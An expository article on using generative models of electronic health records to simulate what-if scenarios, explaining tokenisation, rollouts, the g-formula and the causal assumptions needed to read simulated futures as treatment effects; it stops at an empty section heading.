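# What-if simulation with generative models of electronic health records: method, assumptions and evidence

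## How a model of patient histories is asked a what-if question

What-if simulation uses a generative model of medical records to compare a patient's likely future with the future that would follow some change. Researchers train this model, called a timeline model, on a large number of electronic health records (EHRs), the dated logs of diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and admissions that health systems keep on each patient. Like a language model trained on text, it learns to continue a history one item at a time, for example with a blood test, then a six-hour gap, then a prescription, then a discharge.

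A patient history is a sequence of items, so a researcher can change one before the model continues the sequence. Making the patient fifteen years older, or raising an inflammatory marker, shifts the simulated futures. If this shift shows how age or inflammation affects people, simulation would be very useful, because it takes seconds and a clinical trial takes years. Whether it does depends on what the model has learned and which question the simulation is used to answer, and judging either requires knowing how the simulation works.

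### From a record to a string of entries

An EHR is a set of database tables. One table holds admissions, another prescriptions, another laboratory results, and every row has a timestamp. To build a patient's timeline, engineers merge the rows, sort them by time and translate each row into symbols from a fixed vocabulary. These symbols, which language modellers call tokens, are the entries in the timeline.

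*Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (Renc, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of how patient records are translated into model input. Its model, ETHOS, uses a dozen tables from MIMIC-IV, a research database on more than 200,000 patients from one Boston hospital. ETHOS splits diagnosis codes into up to three pieces, from broad to narrow. For example, E11.65, the code for type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar, becomes "E11" followed by "65". Drug codes are split the same way.

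A vocabulary is a finite list, but a blood test can return almost any value, so Renc and colleagues divided the training results for each test into ten groups by rank. A blood pressure reading then becomes two entries, one that names the measurement and one that gives its tenth, from Q1 to Q10. Thirteen other entries represent time gaps from a few minutes to six months. A gap under five minutes gets no entry, and a gap of 1.4 years becomes three six-month entries in a row. These entries replace the exact timestamps. Age is grouped into five-year bands.

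In a what-if question, changing a lab value has no effect unless the new value falls in a different bin. Suppose the top tenth of results for C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood protein that rises with inflammation, begins at 150 mg/L. Two histories that differ only in having a CRP of 200 or 400 mg/L are then encoded as the same string, so the model cannot predict different futures for them. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) used the ten-bin scheme for their far larger Comet models in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, and acknowledge that it can "compress rare but clinically meaningful extremes". Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 bins in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, where they raised age, CRP and creatinine in the records of COVID-19 patients in Tokyo.

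A model can also treat time as continuous instead of dividing it into bins. Delphi-2M, presented by Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, takes the patient's age as a continuous input and outputs a daily rate for every disease. Those rates determine both which event comes next and when it happens.

### Training on the next entry

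Training consists of one exercise, repeated billions of times on the larger datasets. The model receives a history up to some point and assigns a probability to every item in the vocabulary as the next entry. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the entry which did come next gets a higher probability. Multiply these probabilities along a timeline and the result is the probability of the whole timeline:

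P(e₁, e₂, …, e_T) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × P(e₃ | e₁, e₂) × … × P(e_T | e₁, …, e_T₋₁)

Here e₁ is the first entry, e_T is the last, and the bar means "given". If, after an admission for pneumonia, the probability of a CRP test is 0.6, the probability of a result in a particular bin is 0.2, and the probability of an antibiotic after that result is 0.5, then the sequence of test, result and antibiotic has probability 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence, so the modelling consists entirely of estimating the factors.

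Individual entries are hard to predict. Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Foresight this way on hospital notes. Its average loss on validation records from King's College Hospital in London was 3.14, which means it typically gave a probability of about 4% to the item that came next. A single simulated future therefore means very little, and useful answers come from simulating many.

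The model assigns a probability to a prescription by the same rule as to a potassium result, and its training does not separate the effects of the disease from the decisions of doctors. It therefore learns the treatment policy, meaning how clinicians choose treatments given what they see, together with the course of the illness. The training also does not mark which entries are causes and which are consequences.

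### Edit, sample, count

To simulate a future, a program draws the next entry at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the history, and repeats until the patient dies, goes home or reaches a time limit. Each simulated future is called a rollout. A what-if simulation draws many rollouts from the real history and many from an edited prompt, which is the same history with one or more entries changed.

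Here is an invented case, a woman of 71 with pneumonia. The researcher changes only her CRP.

| Time | Real history | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Female, age 71 | Female, age 71 |
| Day 1, 09:10 | Emergency admission | Emergency admission |
| Day 1, 09:40 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Day 1, 10:05 | Creatinine 0.9 mg/dL | Creatinine 0.9 mg/dL |
| Day 1, 10:05 | CRP 40 mg/L | **CRP 190 mg/L** |
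| One rollout | Antibiotic; 2 days; CRP 22 mg/L; 1 day; discharge home | Antibiotic; 3 hours; intensive care; 4 days; death |

The researcher draws 256 rollouts from each history and counts those in which the patient dies within seven days. Suppose she dies in 23 rollouts from the real history and 41 from the edited one. The estimated risks are 23/256 = 9.0% and 41/256 = 16.0%, so the what-if result is a rise of seven percentage points. The researcher simulates from the real history as well because a model that simulates too many deaths in general will do so from both histories. Comparing simulated deaths with recorded deaths would make that error look like an effect of CRP.

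If the model's true probability of the event is p, an estimate from S rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/S). For p = 10% and S = 256, that is about 1.9 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a shift from 10% to 12% in a single patient would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Averaging over patients also reduces the error. Across 200 patients like this one, the standard error of a single average risk is about 0.13 points.

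Risk estimates are much coarser with few rollouts. Renc and colleagues drew 20 per patient, which allows only 21 possible risk values and gives a standard error of 6.7 percentage points at a true risk of 10%. If a patient's true risk is 1%, about four in five sets of 20 rollouts will contain no event. Waxler and colleagues found that accuracy improved up to roughly 64 rollouts and then began to level off, with rare diseases the most sensitive to the number. Extra rollouts only bring the estimate closer to the model's own probability, so they can't correct a model that is wrong about the patient.

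Comet's rollouts have a maximum length, commonly 2,000 entries, and some reach it before the end of the period in question. Waxler and colleagues drop such a rollout if the event has not yet happened and keep it if it has. This is reasonable enough for forecasting, though it can push the estimate up. It could distort a what-if comparison more, because an edit that makes the patient sicker adds tests and drugs to the simulated days. Those rollouts then reach the limit sooner, and the two sides of the comparison may lose different shares of their rollouts.

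### Where the change goes, and who picks the treatment

In the CRP example, the researcher edits the past by changing an entry already in the record, as one would to change an age or another test result. To ask about a drug, a researcher would more naturally leave the record alone and force a future entry. The history stops at the moment of decision, the researcher appends "corticosteroid prescribed", and the model continues from there. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories*, a paper on generating patient and cell histories under chosen conditions, says that a prescription should alter a patient's trajectory only after the time of the prescription. Forcing a future entry follows this rule automatically, whereas editing the past deliberately breaks it and leaves the altered value among diagnoses and drug orders that go with the original value.

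Whichever method the researcher picks, the model by default also generates the treatments in the simulated days that follow. If the researcher raises the woman's CRP, the rollouts will probably contain more antibiotics and more transfers to intensive care, because clinicians in the training data responded to high values that way. Her simulated risk of death then reflects both the illness and the response to it. If the response is effective enough, a worse test result could even lower the simulated death rate.

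Alternatively, the researcher can fix the treatments by writing a plan, such as one antibiotic every morning and no steroids, and inserting the planned entries at their times. Drugs outside the plan get a probability of zero, and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The rollouts then simulate the illness under that plan. Both designs are legitimate, but they answer different questions, so a change in mortality is hard to interpret without knowing which design produced it.

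### Three questions about one patient

Go back to the woman with pneumonia, and add that in reality she received no corticosteroid and died on day five.

At 10:05 on the first day, a doctor might wonder what happens to patients whose records look like this patient's. This is a forecasting question and doesn't involve cause. Its answer is how often each outcome occurs among such patients under the care they ordinarily receive, and the 23 deaths in 256 rollouts are an estimate of how often they die.

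The doctor might instead want to know what would happen, on average, to patients with the same history if all of them got a corticosteroid at noon, compared with if none did. This is an intervention question, the kind that a randomised trial answers. Forcing the steroid entry may give the wrong answer, because the model learned how patients fared when doctors chose to prescribe the steroid. If doctors reserved it for patients who looked worse in ways that the record does not capture, the simulated steroid can look harmful even if the real one helps.

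After her death, the family might ask whether she would have lived had she been given the drug. This individual counterfactual question is harder still, because it is about this particular patient and must take into account what happened to her. Her death may be a sign of frailty or of a resistant infection, but rollouts that start at 10:05 on day one do not use that information. Even a perfect trial would not settle the question, because different effects on individuals can produce the same trial results. Suppose that 10 of every 100 untreated patients like her die, compared with 8 of every 100 treated ones. The drug might save two of the ten and harm nobody, in which case she would have had a 20% chance of surviving with it, or it might save all ten and kill eight others who would have lived, in which case she would certainly have survived.

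The CRP edit yields a forecast for a different woman, one with the same record except for a CRP of 190. Whether that forecast also applies to the original woman if her inflammation were worse is an intervention question, which the rollouts alone cannot answer. The literature tends to use the word "counterfactual" for all of this. Akagi and colleagues, for example, apply it to their edited simulations without separating the three questions.

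### The main models and what their builders claim

| Model | Records | What the entries hold | Built to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 811,336 patients in three hospital datasets, two from London and one from Boston | Medical concepts that software extracts from free-text notes, plus age, sex and ethnicity | The next disorder, drug, finding or procedure |
| ETHOS | Over 200,000 patients of one Boston hospital | Admissions, diagnoses, drugs, test results, procedures | Death in hospital, length of intensive care stay, readmission |
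| Delphi-2M | 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers for training; 1.93 million Danes for testing | First diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking, alcohol; no drugs or laboratory tests | Rates of more than 1,000 diseases and of death, with simulated futures of up to 20 years |
| Comet, now Curiosity | 118 million patients and 115 billion events from Epic Cosmos, the pooled records of hospitals that use Epic's software | Visits, diagnoses, test results, drug orders, procedures | 78 tasks, among them disease risk, length of stay and readmission |

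These models forecast well. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the event above one who did not, with 0.5 equal to chance. ETHOS reached an AUC of 0.92 for death in hospital. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 ten years ahead. Without retraining, it scored 0.67 in Denmark, compared with 0.69 in a comparable British test. Comet matched or beat specially built models on most of its 78 tasks. These results are evidence about forecast questions only.

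Developers of these models differ on whether the simulations can be interpreted causally. Kraljevic and colleagues, the most hopeful, write that Foresight's simulations "provide a route for counterfactual modelling to allow causal inference", and they propose virtual trials. They also consider it too early to use the model for clinical decisions, because it reproduces past practice, which may not match current guidelines. In May 2025 NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre, described a later national version with access to de-identified data from the 57 million people living in England. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that NHS England paused development in June 2025 after doctors objected to the use of family-practice data originally collected for COVID-19 research.

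Renc and colleagues suggest that ETHOS could model the outcomes of giving a patient drug A or drug B to show which is better. They also call its forecasts "causal", meaning only that each prediction uses only past information. A model can meet that condition and still treat a sign of illness as its cause. They tested forecasts such as mortality and readmission, and good scores on those do not support the drug comparison.

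Shmatko and colleagues are more careful. Delphi-2M learns which diseases tend to follow which, but they "caution against interpreting these as causal relationships" that someone could use to change a patient's future.

Waxler and colleagues leave what-if analysis to future work, with "What if metformin were initiated today?" as their example (metformin is a standard diabetes drug). One of their tests comes close. For patients with diabetes, they started the rollouts immediately after an order for a new medication and forecast strokes, kidney disease and blood sugar. These records look the same as records with a forced drug entry, but the orders were real, so the forecasts concern people whose doctors had decided to prescribe. If a user adds the same entry to the record of someone whose doctor had decided against the drug, the model will treat that patient like one whose doctor had prescribed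 it.

Epic has since renamed the models Curiosity. In February 2026 it opened them to researchers at the organisations that contribute to Cosmos, with tools for exploring projected patient trajectories (Epic, *A Discussion About Curiosity*, 2026). Epic also plans to show clinicians summaries of the simulations during their work.

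## When simulated futures equal the effects of an action

A researcher can always force a drug entry into a record and sample forward, but the simulated outcome can be interpreted as the drug's effect only under certain assumptions. The central result is James Robins's g-formula from 1986 (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*), which computes the outcome of a treatment plan from the probability of each step given the history. A rollout with fixed treatments does the same calculation by sampling, so it needs the same assumptions. The assumptions concern how doctors made their decisions and what they wrote down, and a model can predict very well even when they are false.

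### A perfect predictor with the wrong answer

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have the same infection, 400 of them severely ill and 600 mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The drug cuts the risk of death from 40% to 30% in severe patients and from 10% to 5% in mild ones.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 320 | 96 | 30% |
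| Severe, untreated | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 480 | 48 | 10% |
| All treated | 440 | 102 | 23.2% |
| All untreated | 560 | 80 | 14.3% |

Treated patients die more often because most of them were already severely ill. Epidemiologists find the drug's effect by standardisation, which weights the risk in each severity group by that group's share of the whole population. If doctors treated all 1,000 patients, the risk of death would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. If they treated nobody, it would be 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%. The drug therefore prevents 70 deaths per 1,000 patients, although in the raw comparison it appears to cause 89.

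Now suppose the hospital records only the admission, the drug and the outcome, and a timeline model trains on so many of these records that its next-entry probabilities are exactly right. After an admission, it gives the drug a probability of 44%. It gives death a probability of 23.2% after the drug and 14.3% without it. When the model generates the treatments itself, 18.2% of its rollouts end in death, which matches the 182 deaths among the 1,000 patients. No model could forecast better from these records. But if the researcher forces the drug in one set of rollouts and blocks it in another, the simulated death rate is 23.2% with the drug and 14.3% without it, so the drug appears to increase deaths.

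The researcher next adds a severity entry to each record, between the admission and the treatment decision, and retrains the model. The model now predicts a 30% probability of death for severe patients given the drug and 40% for those not given it. For mild patients, the probabilities are 5% with the drug and 10% without it. The researcher forces the drug in all 1,000 records, then blocks it in all of them, and averages the predictions each time. The averages are 15% with the drug and 22% without it, which is correct. Only the records have changed, not the architecture or the training.

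The severity entry also has to come before the drug. If the hospital's coders add it a day later, the prompt ends with the forced drug, and the model simulates severity from what it learned about patients who got the drug, 73% of whom were severe. The simulated risk is then 0.727 × 30% + 0.273 × 5% = 23.2%, which is again wrong. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a timeline model of intensive care from 127,332 patients of a Massachusetts health system. When several entries share the same minute, they put vital signs and laboratory results ahead of drug orders. They place diagnosis codes at discharge, which stops the model from using them too early but also means that any sign of severity found only in those codes comes too late to correct the comparison.

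### Consistency, exchangeability and positivity

The formal assumptions need a notation for what would have happened under each treatment. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) introduces it with Zeus, who dies five days after a heart transplant and would have lived without it. A is the treatment (1 if he gets the transplant, 0 if not) and Y is the outcome (1 if he dies, 0 if he lives). Y(1) is his outcome with the transplant and Y(0) is his outcome without it. For Zeus, Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, so the transplant caused his death. Nobody can observe both values in one person, so the theory deals with averages, such as the risk of death if every patient with a given history had the treatment.

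Consistency links these hypothetical outcomes to the recorded ones:

if A = a, then Y = Y(a)

The observed outcome of a patient who received the drug is assumed to be Y(1), the outcome the drug would produce. This requires "the drug" to mean one thing. If the same entry covers 5 mg by mouth for some patients and 50 mg by drip for others, there is no single Y(1). The effect of changing a patient's age or CRP value is even harder to define, because it is unclear what action would make the change. The notation also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which is false for vaccines and may be false when intensive care beds run short.

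Sequential exchangeability concerns how doctors choose:

Y(a₁, …, a_T) ⊥ A_t | H_t, at every time t

Here Y(a₁, …, a_T) is the outcome under a plan of treatments, H_t is the record before the decision at time t, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The condition means that patients with the same recorded history had the same chance of each outcome under any given plan, whichever treatment their doctors chose next.

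Robins thought of this as a trial that randomizes treatment at each decision, with probabilities that depend on the patient's record so far. A patient with a worsening test result might have an 80% chance of getting the drug, for example. Two patients with identical records have the same chance, so any difference in their treatment is due to luck. Sequential exchangeability is the assumption that doctors' decisions were, in effect, randomized in this way, however complicated the probabilities. It fails when doctors act on something that isn't in the record. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of family preferences, informal judgements of frailty and an unspoken sense of how ill someone is.

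Positivity requires doctors to have sometimes chosen each option:

P(A_t = a | H_t) > 0, for every option a in the comparison

Feng and colleagues give the example of a protocol under which a creatinine above 3.0 always triggers dialysis. The records then contain no patients with a creatinine of 3.5 who went without dialysis, so they can't show what happens to such patients. A timeline model will still produce rollouts for one by extrapolating from other patients. Developers can build in a check against this. CaMeWM (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026), a model that simulates scans of liver tumours after chemotherapy delivered through the tumour's blood supply, simulates a regimen only if it estimates at least a 5% probability that doctors would have chosen it for a patient with the given history.

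Researchers can check positivity, at least roughly, by counting patients, but they can't check exchangeability from the records because the information that would reveal a violation is missing.

### The g-formula beside the model's own factorisation

Richardson and Rotnitzky use HIV patients whom doctors treat at two times. Let A₁ be the first decision about antiretroviral drugs, L a later blood test showing whether the count of CD4 immune cells is high, A₂ the second decision, and Y survival. A timeline model gives the record a probability in time order, by the chain rule:

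P(a₁, l, a₂, y) = P(a₁) × P(l | a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁, l) × P(y | a₁, l, a₂)

The factors for a₁ and a₂ describe what doctors do, and the factors for l and y describe what happens to patients. The g-formula for a plan that fixes both treatments deletes the doctors' factors, keeps the patients' factors and adds up over the possible test results:

P(Y(a₁, a₂) = y) = Σ_l P(l | a₁) × P(y | a₁, l, a₂)

Every factor also depends on the patient's history before the first decision, which these lines leave out for brevity.

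| Step | Rollout under ordinary care | Rollout under a plan |
|---|---|---|
| First treatment | Drawn from the doctors' learned habits | The plan sets it |
| CD4 count | Drawn from the learned probabilities | Same learned probabilities |
| Second treatment | Drawn from the doctors' learned habits | The plan sets it |
| Survival | Drawn from the learned probabilities | Same learned probabilities |

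The proof starts with the quantity on the left, the chance of outcome y if everyone followed the plan. Exchangeability at the first decision makes this equal to the chance among patients who got a₁. The next step splits those patients by test result l and weights each group by P(l | a₁). Exchangeability at the second decision makes the chance within each group equal to the chance among its members who got a₂. These patients followed the plan, so by consistency their hypothetical outcome Y(a₁, a₂) is their recorded outcome Y, and the formula follows. Positivity guarantees that such patients exist; without them, P(y | a₁, l, a₂) would be undefined.

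A program can estimate the sum by sampling, which is the practical method because thousands of possible entries over many days make the sum too long to write out in full. The program writes a₁ into the record, draws l, writes a₂ regardless of l, and draws y. It repeats this many times and counts how often each y occurs. This is a rollout with fixed treatments, and Lyu and colleagues describe writing a treatment into a record and sampling forward as a form of Monte Carlo g-computation. The plan may also be a rule, such as "treat if the CD4 count is low", which the program applies to each simulated result. Some neural networks implement the g-formula by design, though researchers have mostly tested them on simulated patients.

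If the assumptions fail, the program still runs, but P(y | a₁, l, a₂) is only the survival rate of patients whose doctors made those choices, and the rollout forecasts the future of the kind of person who got the treatment. Gao and colleagues warn that a generator trained on such records can reproduce doctors' past choices of treatment instead of simulating what the treatments do. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that simulate patients, treats forecasting and comparing treatments as separate capabilities, and lists appropriate causal assumptions among the conditions for the comparison. *LifeLong Digital Twin* (2026), a paper on forecasting lifelong health histories, notes that an altered input text and a new forecast "alone cannot establish" the effect of an action. Akagi and colleagues left alternative drugs out of their COVID-19 simulations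 because they judged that simulating treatment choices "requires robust causal simulation modeling".

Practical details also determine which factors a program keeps. In the protocol of *FlatASCEND* (2026), a timeline model for testing drug effects, the program appends the drug to each patient's record in one arm and a comparator in the other. It then generates 200 to 500 rollouts per patient in each arm, blocking every drug of the same class. The model still generates all other drugs, so the comparison applies to one drug class under otherwise ordinary care, much as in a trial that leaves the rest of treatment to the patient's doctor. The program also samples each entry from only the 20 most probable candidates. Rarer entries, probably including death on many days, cannot occur, so the factors for patients differ slightly from those the model learned. Lyu and colleagues sample from the full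 list.

### When a test result is both an effect and a reason

In the HIV example, the first treatment affects the CD4 count, which then influences the choice of the second treatment. Epidemiologists call this treatment-confounder feedback. Feng and colleagues describe a version from intensive care, in which a dose of fluids raises a patient's blood pressure, which then influences whether doctors give a vasopressor, a drug that raises it further. Ordinary statistical methods give biased estimates here whether or not the analyst adjusts for blood pressure.

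An example with invented numbers shows why. Fluids lower a patient's chance of still having low blood pressure an hour later from 60% to 30%. Patients with low pressure die 50% of the time without a vasopressor and 30% of the time with one. Patients with normal pressure die 10% of the time either way. Doctors give the vasopressor to 90% of patients with low pressure and 10% of the rest.

Among patients who had fluids, regardless of blood pressure, 25.9% die with the vasopressor and 11.8% without it. The drug appears harmful because doctors gave it to the sicker patients. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure shows the vasopressor's benefit but makes fluids look useless. Fluids save lives by raising blood pressure, so among patients with the same pressure, whether low or normal, the death rate is the same with or without fluids.

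The g-formula averages the risk of death over the blood pressures that each plan would produce. With fluids and no vasopressor, the risk is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. With neither, it is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. With fluids and then a vasopressor for everyone, it is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%. A rollout does this averaging automatically, because the model simulates a new blood pressure after each forced treatment. This is the best theoretical reason to simulate whole futures instead of fitting one regression of the outcome on all the treatments.

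Simulation loses this advantage if the researcher changes a treatment but keeps the measurements that followed it. For example, if the researcher deletes fluids from a real record but keeps the blood pressure taken afterward, the model continues from a pressure that the fluids helped produce. This repeats the analyst's mistake of holding that pressure constant. To simulate a different first treatment, the researcher has to cut the record at that treatment and let the model generate everything after it.

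### More patients, larger models and more detailed records

In the hospital that does not record severity, the drug's apparent harm of 8.9 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.5 points with 1,000 patients and about 0.08 points with a million. The extra data make the estimate more precise, but it is still wrong. A larger model doesn't help either, because better training only brings its predictions closer to 23.2% and 14.3%, the correct next-entry probabilities, which differ by the same 8.9 points.

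No method that uses only the records could do better. Suppose all patients at a second hospital are equally ill, doctors treat 44% of them at random, and the drug raises the death rate from 14.3% to 23.2%. If neither hospital records severity, their records are statistically identical. Any procedure that uses only the records must therefore give the same answer for both hospitals, even though the drug saves lives in the first and kills in the second. Statisticians say the effect is not identifiable from such data. Gao and colleagues state the general proposition that, without exchangeability, the observed distribution does not generally determine the value of a treatment, even when doctors use both options often.

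The best argument for timeline models is that more information about each patient can help, and these models can use thousands of entries where a conventional study might adjust for a few dozen variables. Suppose the first hospital does not record severity but does record a sign of it, such as a fast heart rate, that correctly classifies 80% of severe patients and 80% of mild patients. Standardising over this sign gives a risk of 20.7% with the drug and 16.0% without it, so the drug still looks harmful. With five such signs whose errors are independent, the risks are 16.7% with the drug and 20.1% without it. The drug now looks beneficial, but the estimated benefit is only about half the true seven points. Real signs of severity tend to be wrong about the same patients, so five of them would probably help less than this, and nobody can tell from the records how many are enough.

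Confounding by indication persists even in intensive care records, which are among the most detailed in medicine. Lyu and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, which doctors start when blood pressure is low and not recovering, so a model may predict lower pressure after the drug. When they added treatments to patients' records, a treatment with the opposite effect moved the forecast of the value that doctors wanted to correct in the same direction as the right treatment did. The drugs' effects can't explain this result, but it would be expected if a treatment order mainly indicates that a patient is ill.

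### How a drug with no effect can seem to have one

Even if all the assumptions hold, estimating the factors separately can produce an apparent effect where none exists, a problem known as the g-null paradox. *Estimation of Effects of Sequential Treatments by Reparameterizing Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Robins and Wasserman, 2013, dating from 1997) illustrates this with a trial that randomises AIDS patients' doses of the drug AZT at two times. In the example, AZT causes anaemia but has no effect on viral load. Poor immune function, which nobody measures, causes both anaemia and a high viral load.

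A simplified version with a single treatment shows what the model has to learn. In this invented population, half the patients have poor immune function. Of these, 80% end up with a high viral load, compared with 20% of the others, whether or not they take AZT. Without AZT, anaemia develops in 40% of patients with poor immune function and 10% of the rest. With AZT, the figures are 60% and 40%.

| Treatment | Anaemic | High viral load if anaemic | High viral load if not anaemic | High viral load overall |
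|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AZT | 25% | 68% | 44% | 50% |
| AZT | 50% | 56% | 44% | 50% |

AZT changes how many patients are anaemic. It also makes anaemia a weaker sign of poor immune function, because the drug can cause anaemia too. The two changes cancel exactly, so the overall figure stays at 50%. A model that learns the factor for anaemia and the factor for viral load separately will estimate no effect only if its errors preserve that cancellation.

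Robins and Wasserman proved that the usual statistical models can't represent a drug with no effect in this setting. They used a linear regression for viral load and a logistic regression for anaemia. With these in the g-formula, the predicted viral load is the sum of a straight line and an S-shaped curve in the first dose. The two can't cancel at every dose, so the prediction is flat only if both are flat. The S-curve isn't flat, because the first dose affects anaemia and anaemia predicts viral load. In a large enough study, the analyst will therefore almost certainly find an effect of a drug that has none, and adding a few interaction terms does not fix this.

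McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021), in *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, measured the error in 250 simulated studies of 10,000 people each, in which the treatment had no effect on an outcome that averaged 500. With a continuous dose, the simplest models produced a false effect of 18 when there was one follow-up time point, 49 with five and 50 with ten. The most flexible models produced false effects of 0.6, −5 and −14 respectively, and with ten time points only 73% of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value of zero. McGrath and colleagues also show that the same misfit can bias estimates when a drug does work, and that it can be avoided with a two-level treatment if the coefficients happen to balance exactly.

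A timeline model is much more flexible than these regressions, so Robins and Wasserman's proof does not apply to it directly. The danger remains, though it is probably milder. The model is trained to predict each entry well, not to get a cancellation across entries right, and coarse bins for laboratory values remove detail from the history that the cancellation depends on. McGrath and colleagues caution against assuming that machine learning solves the problem, because estimates based only on machine-learned factors can be worse than those from conventional models.

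### Errors over a long rollout

Gao and colleagues prove that the error in the final answer is at most the sum of the errors in the learned factors, where a factor's error is the largest difference between the true and learned probabilities of any event. Three factors that are each off by 0.01 can therefore shift a simulated risk by at most three percentage points.

The same argument extends to a rollout, where every entry has its own factor. If each factor is off by 0.001, the error bound reaches 1 after 1,000 entries and no longer rules anything out. Comet's rollouts can run to 2,000 entries. This is a worst case, and in practice many errors will offset one another, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

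How quickly errors grow also depends on the patient. Farzi, Michopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twin Generator for In Silico Clinical Trial Simulation*, simulate people at risk of dementia and derive a bound in which later steps magnify or shrink the error made at each step:

error at time t ≤ Σ_k ε_k × L_{k+1} × … × L_t

Here ε_k is the error made at step k, and L_k is the most that step can multiply a difference between two simulated patients. With an error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the bound levels off at about 0.1 if every L_k is 0.9, but reaches 1 if every L_k is 1 and about 26 if every L_k is 1.05. Small errors tend to die out in a stable patient but may grow in one close to organ failure. Farzi and colleagues did not estimate ε_k or L_k for their model, so the bound describes how errors propagate but does not guarantee that they stay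 small.

Developers can test long rollouts under ordinary care by comparing simulated outcomes with real ones. Epidemiologists who use the g-formula run the same check, which they call the natural course, and McGrath and colleagues recommend it for catching models that fit badly. A model that fails this check should not be used to simulate treatment plans. Passing is weaker evidence that the model can simulate a plan, because a plan takes the rollout into histories that doctors seldom produced. If doctors make the planned choice 80% of the time each day, about 11% of patients will have followed a ten-day plan, and about one in 800 a thirty-day plan. The model has to learn the probabilities it needs for the plan from those few patients, but its forecasting score is calculated from all patients. Feng and colleagues call this problem positivity erosion, and warn that models can predict well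 on recorded care and still give systematically biased treatment effects.

### Two models that agree on every trial and disagree about one patient

If the record holds everything that influenced the doctors, the learned factors are perfect and doctors used every option, fixed-treatment rollouts are enough to answer any intervention question about the plans being compared. They still cannot show what would have happened to a particular patient.

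Oberst and Sontag (2019) prove this with a small example in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Here are their numbers with clinical labels added.

| State next day | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 25% | 0% |
| On the ward | 25% | 25% |
| In intensive care | 30% | 25% |
| Dead | 20% | 50% |

A patient had treatment A and is on the ward. Where would she be if she had had treatment B instead? Suppose each patient has a hidden number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything about her that the table leaves out. A model divides this range into intervals, one per state, each as long as that state's probability. The patient ends up in the state whose interval contains her number.

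One model lists the states in the order of the table. Under A, the ward occupies 0.25 to 0.50, so her number lies there. Under B, home has no interval, the ward occupies 0 to 0.25, and intensive care occupies 0.25 to 0.50, so she would have been in intensive care. Another model lists death before intensive care. Under A, the ward still occupies 0.25 to 0.50, but under B death occupies 0.25 to 0.75, so she would have died. Both models reproduce every percentage in the table, and they would fit data from a trial of any size equally well.

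Timeline models have the same ambiguity. Software can use such a random number to pick each simulated entry. If a researcher edits a patient's timeline and reuses the random numbers from the original simulation to recreate that patient's alternative future, the result could depend on the order in which the vocabulary is listed.

Oberst and Sontag propose a rule called counterfactual stability to exclude the less sensible answers. A patient should move from her actual state to another only if the change of treatment made the other state more likely relative to her own. Switching from A to B leaves the probability of the ward unchanged and lowers that of intensive care, so the rule forbids moving her from the ward to intensive care.

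Their method for satisfying the rule, the Gumbel-max construction, works as follows. For each possible state, take the logarithm of its probability, add a random number from a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and pick the state with the largest total:

state = the j that maximises log p_j + g_j

Over many draws, this reproduces any set of probabilities exactly. For a patient whose outcome is known, the program draws random numbers g_j that are compatible with that outcome, then reuses them with the probabilities for the other treatment. Under treatment B, the patient on the ward would have had a 77% chance of still being there and a 23% chance of having died. This method works with any model that gives probabilities over a finite list of states, so a researcher could add it to a timeline model after training.

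The answer still rests on an assumption that data can't test, as Oberst and Sontag acknowledge. With only two treatments and two outcomes, counterfactual stability reduces to an older assumption called monotonicity, under which a drug that helps on average never harms anyone. In the earlier example of the woman with pneumonia, trial results left her chance of surviving with the drug anywhere from 20% to 100%, and monotonicity fixes it at 20%. Courts ask Robins's old question in the same form when they want to know whether a chemical probably caused a particular worker's death. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Robins and Sander Greenland proved that even without confounding, epidemiological data can only put bounds on that probability.

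Hidden confounding adds a separate error. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) reports a test in Oberst and Sontag's simulator of sepsis patients, where diabetes affects how patients respond. Individual estimates that ignored the confounding were inaccurate, much more so for diabetic patients.

Gao and colleagues apply the distinction to tumour scans. Under their assumptions, the data determine the range of scans to expect under each regimen for patients with a given history, but not which scan under one regimen goes with which scan under the other in the same person. Pairing them would take a further assumption, for example that a patient who does better than most under one regimen would also do so under the other. They therefore present CaMeWM's images as samples of what a regimen does to such patients, and don't claim to show the scan a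 particular patient would have had.

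## What it means to change a patient's age, CRP or creatinine

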